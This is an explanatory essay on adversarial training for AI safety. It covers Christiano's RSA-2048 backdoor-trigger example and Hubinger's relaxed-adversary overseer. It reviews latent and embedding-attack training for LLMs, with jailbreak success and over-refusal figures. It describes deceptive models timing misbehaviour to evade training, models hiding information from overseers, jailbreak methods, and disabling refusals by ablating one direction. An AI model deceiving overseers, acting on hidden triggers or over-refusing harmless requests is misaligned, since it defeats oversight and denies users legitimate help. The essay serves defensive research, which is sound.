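Christiano's best-known example of a failure that ordinary adversarial training cannot find involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors is easy, but no one has published the correct pair. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those factors, then behaves badly. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly couldn't produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour, because it would have to factor the number first. If someone later published the factors, the deployed model would misbehave when given them.

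The example still works in December 2026. On 1 December, *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the factoring record, listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set that record in September using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. In late November, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but that there was no public evidence for it.

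With pseudo-inputs, the adversary only has to submit "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance of such an input appearing in deployment, and a 99% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 9.9%. The optimiser can lower this penalty by changing what the model would do after seeing the factors, but the overseer must be able to recognise this change without testing the model on the factors.

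Hubinger extended the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. A model's trigger might be evidence that the year is 2030, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when he wrote. The factors of RSA-2048 certainly exist, but the adversary could not show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does. An overseer that dismissed every condition no one can yet satisfy would miss models like these.

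### Failures that occur at random

A model can also be dangerous without any trigger, if it simply has a small chance of misbehaving at each step. Here Hubinger estimated what ordinary testing can show. Let p be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step. Before testing, treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the uniform prior. The model then behaves acceptably at all m training steps. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of p becomes

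$$(m+1)\,p^m,$$

which concentrates near p = 1 as m grows. For a given p, the chance of n acceptable deployment steps in a row is pⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)\,p^m\,dp = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1},$$

so the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

$$1 - \frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After 1,000,000 acceptable training steps, the chance of a failure in 10,000 deployment steps is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take roughly ten million acceptable steps. If deployment lasts as long as training, the chance is almost one half. The uniform prior is cautious because it assigns the same likelihood to a model that always fails as to one that never does. Hubinger hoped that a more realistic prior would give lower figures.

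The estimate requires the steps to be independent and the conditions in training and deployment to be identical, so that p stays the same. The RSA-2048 model violates the second requirement. It would pass a billion training steps without giving any information about what it does after seeing the factors.

If the system can survive isolated failures, the chance of disaster is much smaller. Hubinger's simulations suggested that if the chance of at least one failure is ε, the chance of d failures at any time in deployment is roughly εᵈ, and the chance of d failures in a row is roughly εᵈ/nᵈ⁻¹. In the example above, the uniform prior gives about one in 10,000 for two failures and one in 50 million for two in a row. These estimates depend heavily on the failures being independent, and a fault that makes the model misbehave once might well make it misbehave again at the next step.

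A deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment might deliberately misbehave at random, since by chance it might do so only in deployment. If it behaves well at each step with probability p, its chance of behaving well for m training steps and then misbehaving at least once in n deployment steps is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ). This is greatest when pⁿ = m/(m + n). If such a model survives training, its chance of misbehaving in deployment is then n/(m + n), which is again about 1% in the example. It would also have a 63% chance of revealing itself during training. So even a hostile model gains little from random misbehaviour if conditions are identical and deployment is short compared with training, but it gains a great deal from any detectable difference between training and deployment.

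### What the overseer must be able to do

Hubinger listed the conditions that the overseer and adversary must meet for the penalty to give a strong guarantee:

1. Whenever the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below a chosen limit, the true chance is below that limit.
2. For any model whose true chance is above the limit, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
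3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model, and the overseer can be confident that its chance of misbehaving is below the limit.

Accurate estimates are hard to obtain because the overseer cannot sample inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger answered that the overseer needs to consider only conditions that the model can test, since other conditions should not affect whether the model misbehaves. The overseer can use the information in the model, so it should be able to identify every condition that the model can test. This works only if the overseer can extract that information, and a deceptive model would have a reason to hide it.

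An overseer that is suspicious by default makes bad models easier to catch, because the adversary needs only a plausible reason for concern, but it also makes good models harder to approve. If the overseer initially assigns a 10% chance of misbehaviour to any model it does not understand, and the limit is 0.1%, a harmless but opaque model fails. Hubinger therefore considered the last condition the most critical. Meeting it requires a model that performs well and can be understood by the overseer in enough detail to trust, which he called the problem of transparency.

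The overseer must also be trustworthy, even though it uses the model it oversees. Hubinger suggested that an earlier, trusted version of the model could check later ones before they became able to deceive it. Suppose that this ability takes at least 1,000 training updates to develop. The trusted version could check the model just before then and, if it found unacceptable behaviour, use a binary search of about ten checks to find the update where the behaviour began. Training could then restart from just before that update. The main difficulty is knowing how many updates can safely pass between checks.

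A reader objected that training on the overseer's judgement could also teach a model to appear acceptable. Hubinger replied that the judgement needs to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Before that point, the danger is that gradient descent will overfit to the overseer's signal, a problem he thought developers could solve. Catastrophic overfitting gives some reason to doubt this, because it happens in image classifiers without any deception.

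### Shah's objections and Christiano's replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any of Christiano's techniques would provide guarantees. He considered the lack of a specification a nearly decisive objection to verification. He thought one model might in principle serve as the specification for another, but verification methods usually rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification.

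Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would require orders of magnitude more queries than training the model did, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. He counted a property as easy if, for example, a random model has it or a small change to any model can produce it. Shah agreed that his objection did not apply in every case and so was not a clear obstruction.

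Results for image classifiers suggest that few useful properties are easy in this sense. Certified training for robustness to small pixel changes greatly lowers the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers on unaltered images, even though a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust. Acceptable behaviour may be easier to combine with good performance, since a model can usually fall back on doing nothing, but no one has measured how much training for it lowers performance.

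Shah objected to adversarial training because, although an adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, it would be very hard to argue convincingly that it had. Croce and Hein's tests of published defences show how easily researchers can overestimate a search. In an exchange with another critic, Christiano set a more modest standard. If a failure exists, the adversary should be much more likely to find it in training than the world is to trigger it in deployment. Relaxed attacks help because they make the adversary's task easier than triggering the failure in deployment. Developers would still need some way to measure whether their search met this standard.

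### Good behaviour in impossible situations

Allowing a larger set of attacks may also make the training requirement too strict. IBP rejects the worked network because of a hidden state that no input can produce, and a relaxed adversary could reject a harmless AI system for a similar reason. For example, latent adversarial training lets the adversary change a model's internal states directly. If a harmless model has a part that predicts a hostile opponent's actions, the adversary could make that part control the model's own actions. Christiano warned that an adversary with too much power could trivially cause a catastrophic failure.

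Shah found a related problem with the assumption in *Learning with catastrophes* that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. If the oracle judges only outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer can calculate, some environment will produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the agent does. Developers would have to limit the environments or judge the agent's decisions as well. Christiano's oracle partly does both, because it should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision after plausible observations.

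Hubinger's probabilities limit the penalty more gradually. A situation with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring adds at most one billionth to the penalty, even if the model would certainly misbehave in it. But the correct probability for a pseudodistribution or an unreachable hidden state is zero, so an overseer with perfect knowledge would ignore the attack. Telling impossible attacks from possible ones is the hard search that the relaxation was meant to avoid. An overseer without that knowledge must either penalise some harmless models or risk dismissing an attack that can happen.

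## Attacking the internal states of language models

Researchers have tried relaxed attacks on language models, in which the adversary changes the model's internal states instead of writing a prompt. Training then teaches the model to behave well despite the change. These methods resemble COLT's attacks on the hidden states of image classifiers, but they don't use bounds, because language models lack most of what makes bounds useful.

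Tokens are discrete, so PGD, which relies on small changes such as making a pixel slightly brighter, cannot search over text directly. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than 10⁹⁰ choices. Interval bounds also loosen with depth, and even Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers. A classifier has a fixed list of scores to compare, but harmful text has no such simple margin. A language model can word the same dangerous instructions in so many ways that nobody can list all the outputs a verifier should rule out.

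### Word substitutions

Bounds work on text if the network only classifies it and the attacker may only swap words for listed synonyms. The perturbation region is then finite, though too large to search exhaustively. A 100-word review with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰⁰ versions, more than 10⁷⁷.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applied IBP to this problem. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. IBP takes the smallest and largest values of each number across a word and its synonyms, which form a box, and carries that box through the network. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, training on the resulting bounds gave 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for adding altered reviews to the training data.

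A box around the synonyms can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a word and its only synonym have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is 0.5 for both words. The box also contains (0, 0), so IBP's lower bound is −0.5. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both embeddings, is the line segment between them, and the margin is 0.5 everywhere on it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a similar shape, a simplex, before applying IBP.

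The hull still contains points that are not words. If the margin were |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5, both words would be safe, but the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) would have a margin of −0.5. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) trains on attacks that search the hull for such mixtures. The worst point in the hull is at least as bad as the worst permitted sentence, so an exact search would give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A gradient search may miss that point, so the loss it finds could be above or below the loss on the worst permitted sentence. The training still produced embeddings that made classifiers more robust without any other defence.

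Depth soon became an obstacle for IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, a widely used language model. The paper's own method, which applies a form of smoothing to internal representations, had a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB. But these guarantees cover only word substitutions, so they don't hold against an attacker who rewrites a whole sentence.

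### Redwood's search for concrete failures

Even without a region to bound, developers can search for actual texts that cause failures. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in an experiment that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a story generator. The generator proposed a fourth sentence to follow three it was given, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Human contractors decided what counted as an injury, and a missed injury represented a catastrophe.

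The adversarial training had three rounds, each adding a new kind of example:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, which supplied 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to defeat the original classifier and 26 minutes to defeat the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Most of the remaining failures were less severe, but the researchers could still construct serious ones. Doubling the time an attacker needs is a small gain if a single failure would be catastrophic.

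The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations collected without an adversary. Two misses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.26% at 95% confidence, so this test is too small to show whether training reduced the rate. The low rates also depended on a strict threshold, at which the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could produce another continuation, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

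Training on concrete text uses only real failures, so the classifier never has to withstand an impossible attack. The disadvantage is that the failures must first be found, and here people had to find most of them.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the search easier by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges posts by Christiano and Hubinger on the idea. It argues that later layers represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a small change there might trigger a failure that would be hard to find by writing prompts. The change to the activations takes the place of Hubinger's pseudo-inputs, and gradient descent can search for it.

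Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only try to raise the model's loss on good answers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a version aimed at particular bad behaviour. It works as follows:

1. The developers collect harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
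2. They choose the layers to attack. Sheshadri and colleagues found that four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one.
3. For each request, PGD searches for a change to the activations that makes the harmful answer likely. The change applies only to the request's tokens, and its Euclidean length in each layer has a fixed limit.
4. With this change in place, the optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
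5. The developers also train on harmless requests, or penalise departures from the original model's answers to them, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

In symbols, let f(x) be the activations for request x, y the refusal and ỹ the harmful answer. For a single layer, the attack looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta\big(\tilde y \mid f(x)+\delta\big),$$

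and training lowers

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y \mid f(x)+\delta^*\big) + \log p_\theta\big(\tilde y \mid f(x)+\delta^*\big).$$

These probabilities take the place of a margin. They measure how likely a model is to give one particular harmful answer, and it could be very unlikely to give that answer but still give a different harmful one.

The required computation is modest. A recent replication in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 PGD steps per attack and 500 training steps in total. It limited each change to a length of 6, but such a number has no obvious meaning. Casper and colleagues found it hard to choose the limit in a principled way, and their results also depended on which layer they chose.

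### Attacks on input embeddings

The embeddings are the first internal state of a language model, so an adversary can attack them in the same way. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let PGD move each token's embedding a short distance in any direction, and called the resulting method continuous adversarial training (CAT). The altered embeddings usually match no real token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that CAT makes this relaxation because finding strong attacks in actual text takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

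CAT takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks found by GCG, an automated search for extra tokens to add to a request. Each attack takes about 2,570 passes through the network in R2D2 and 20 in CAT. One update of the weights took 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT, although R2D2 also used larger batches.

CAT's loss has the same two terms as LAT's. The second, which penalises harmful answers, can keep falling even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, lowering the probability of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the loss by 6.9. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs so that training stops optimising each term past a set value. They also developed a variant, CAPO, which limits how far the model departs from the original and needs no separate data on harmless requests.

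Training models to withstand altered embeddings also made them more robust to text attacks. On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Phi-3, a small model, withstood all three main attacks on all 40 test requests after training with CAPO. Training without any attack did not improve robustness, so the embedding attacks were necessary for the improvement.

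Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks also had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four versions, which is too few to show that one attack can reliably replace the other.

### Why these attacks give no upper bound

Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks, because the adversary can reach internal states that no input produces. The loss under a latent attack would be an upper bound on what any prompt could cause only if the permitted changes could reach every state that real prompts can produce and the search found the worst one, and neither is guaranteed.

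Suppose a model refuses a request when one hidden value is below 2 and gives a harmful answer otherwise. The original wording produces a value of 0, and an unusual rewording produces 3. An adversary who can change the value by at most 1 finds no failure, even though the rewording would succeed. If the limit is 2.5, the adversary may find a failure at 2.2, a value that perhaps no prompt produces. Training the model to refuse at 2.2 may also make it refuse at 3, so training against an impossible attack can improve resistance to a real one, but the improvement isn't guaranteed to extend that far.

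Let S be the set of states that real prompts for the same harmful request can produce, and B the set of states the adversary may use. If B contains S, then

$$\max_{h \in S} L(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in B} L(h), \qquad L_{\text{found}} \;\le\; \max_{h \in B} L(h).$$

If B contains S, neither the true worst case nor the loss found by PGD can exceed the maximum loss over B, but either could be larger than the other. Otherwise, the true worst case can exceed that maximum. COLT avoided this problem by computing a set that provably contained every reachable state, whereas LAT developers choose the size of B by trying several values and keeping one that works well.

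The same limits apply when researchers use these attacks to test a finished model. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses embedding attacks as stress tests and describes them as strong approximations to the worst case. A successful embedding attack also doesn't show that some text input would have the same effect.

### First results

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on the open models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column is for attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. Refusal training is the same kind of training without an adversary.

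| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The method used nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. On Llama-2-7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. But training against embedding attacks alone had already reduced every attack's success rate on that model to 4.3% or less, which left little for training against latent attacks to improve.

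The near-perfect score on harmless requests depended on the test. *MixAT* (2025) used XSTest, whose 250 harmless requests are designed to reveal excessive refusals, to test the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The model answered 63.6% of them, while the original Llama-3 answered 98.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 also refused a harmless request, a plain command to tell a story, but answered it when they phrased it politely. Polite phrasing got it to answer harmful requests too, which suggests that training had partly taught the model to react to the style of a request.

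### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested these models with more varied attacks. The MixAT paper counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks obtains a harmful answer. Its method paraphrases many of the harmful requests in persuasive language and then runs the embedding attack around each paraphrase. This moves the search closer to prompts that real attackers use. The table gives the paper's results for Llama-3-8B on 40 harmful requests, with the estimated price of the computation.

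| Training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests broken | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | 90.0% | – |
| CAT | 48.4% | 82.5% | $32 |
| LAT, released model | 63.6% | 40.0% | – |
| LAT, retrained | 84.4% | 67.5% | $7 |
| MixAT | 40.0% | 25.0% | $8–22 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 47.6% | 15.0% | $64 |

CAT had looked strong against a few attacks, but it fails on most harmful requests when the attacker can try several. MixAT is far more robust but refuses three fifths of the harmless requests. It balanced robustness and helpfulness better on Zephyr-7B, where it answered 74.0% of harmless requests and attacks succeeded on 15.0% of harmful ones. The researchers could not reproduce the released LAT model's robustness with the public code. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences are unreliable.

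In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argued that the main weakness lies outside the small region around each training prompt. A model may withstand an elaborate attack but comply if someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. DAT then runs CAT's embedding attack on those prompts. They tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests with five attacks, one of which also used prompts written by a diffusion model.

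| Training | Most successful of the other four attacks | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

These results show that the training attacks fall far short of covering real text. CAT and LAT hold up well against four attacks but fail on about nine requests in ten under the fifth, whose prompts come from a different source. DAT's lead on the fifth attack is less informative, because its training prompts came from the same method. It does about as well as the rest on the other four. DAT needs both of its parts, because when the model was trained on the diffusion-written prompts without the embedding attack, one of those four attacks succeeded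 88% of the time. The original model's score on harmless requests is much lower here than in the MixAT study, although both used XSTest, so such scores are comparable only within a study.

Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding changes. The adversary may then reach any prompt of the same length, but a short gradient search explores very little of that space. They also proved that DAT's training objective approximates the average worst-case loss over real prompts. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most d in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the objective differs from that average by at most 2Md. With M = 1 and d = 0.1, the gap could be 0.2. Nobody can measure d for all the harmful prompts people might write, and the theorem assumes that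 the inner maximum is computed exactly, which PGD doesn't do.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, addressed a different kind of narrowness. Ordinary LAT finds one change at a time and aims at one prepared answer, whereas real attacks produce many kinds of harmful response. Their method learns a set of changes to an early layer and measures the average shift cₖ that each causes in a later one. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix C whose columns are these shifts, for which

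$$\lVert C\rVert_* \;\le\; \sum_k \lVert c_k\rVert_2,$$

with equality only if the shifts are at right angles. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only about 1.41 if they are identical. The objective therefore favours changes that are strong and have different effects, without specifying any harmful answer in advance.

Chen and colleagues tested the models under seven attacks and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the average score over the attacks, followed by the share of harmless but sensitive requests that each model refused. Lower is better for both.

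| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4% | 6.3 / 27.4% | 10.9 / 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

All the methods make the answers less harmful and increase refusals. The new method's largest gain was against an attack that hides requests in computer code, where the other methods achieved little. Using the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as using all 512, which supports the idea that variety matters more than number. However, some training prompts came from the same benchmark as the refusal test, and the seven attacks did not include the diffusion-written prompts that broke most earlier defences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their changes still cover only a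 limited set of directions around the model's normal activations.

These comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even Chen and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, tested models released in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Hidden triggers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) may be useful for more than resisting known attacks. Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary that perturbs the model's internal states might activate this hidden behaviour without finding the trigger. Researchers can test this by planting a backdoor in a model and then applying LAT without using the backdoor's trigger.

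Casper and colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier and several language models, then tried to remove them with LAT, with mixed results. In the image classifier, LAT removed patch triggers much better than ordinary adversarial training did, but its advantage was tiny for triggers that occur naturally in photographs. They also planted the same triggers in Llama-2-7B in two text-generation experiments with different training data. LAT did better than embedding attacks in one and worse in the other. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the planted behaviour.

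Sheshadri and colleagues reported that training with targeted attacks removed backdoors more effectively than the same training without them. They suggested that latent adversarial training solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only under certain conditions. This claim goes too far because, although their adversary had no access to the trigger, the researchers had a rough description of the unwanted response to aim at. Developers who suspect an unknown flaw may have neither the trigger nor such a description.

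LAT can also help an attacker who has access to the model's internals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that, after LAT, two directions in the activations accounted for about 75% of the variation in how the model represented harmful and harmless requests, more than in the other models tested. This made it easier to disable refusals by removing a single direction. Casper and colleagues did not aim to defend against such attackers, but anyone who downloads an open model can alter its activations.
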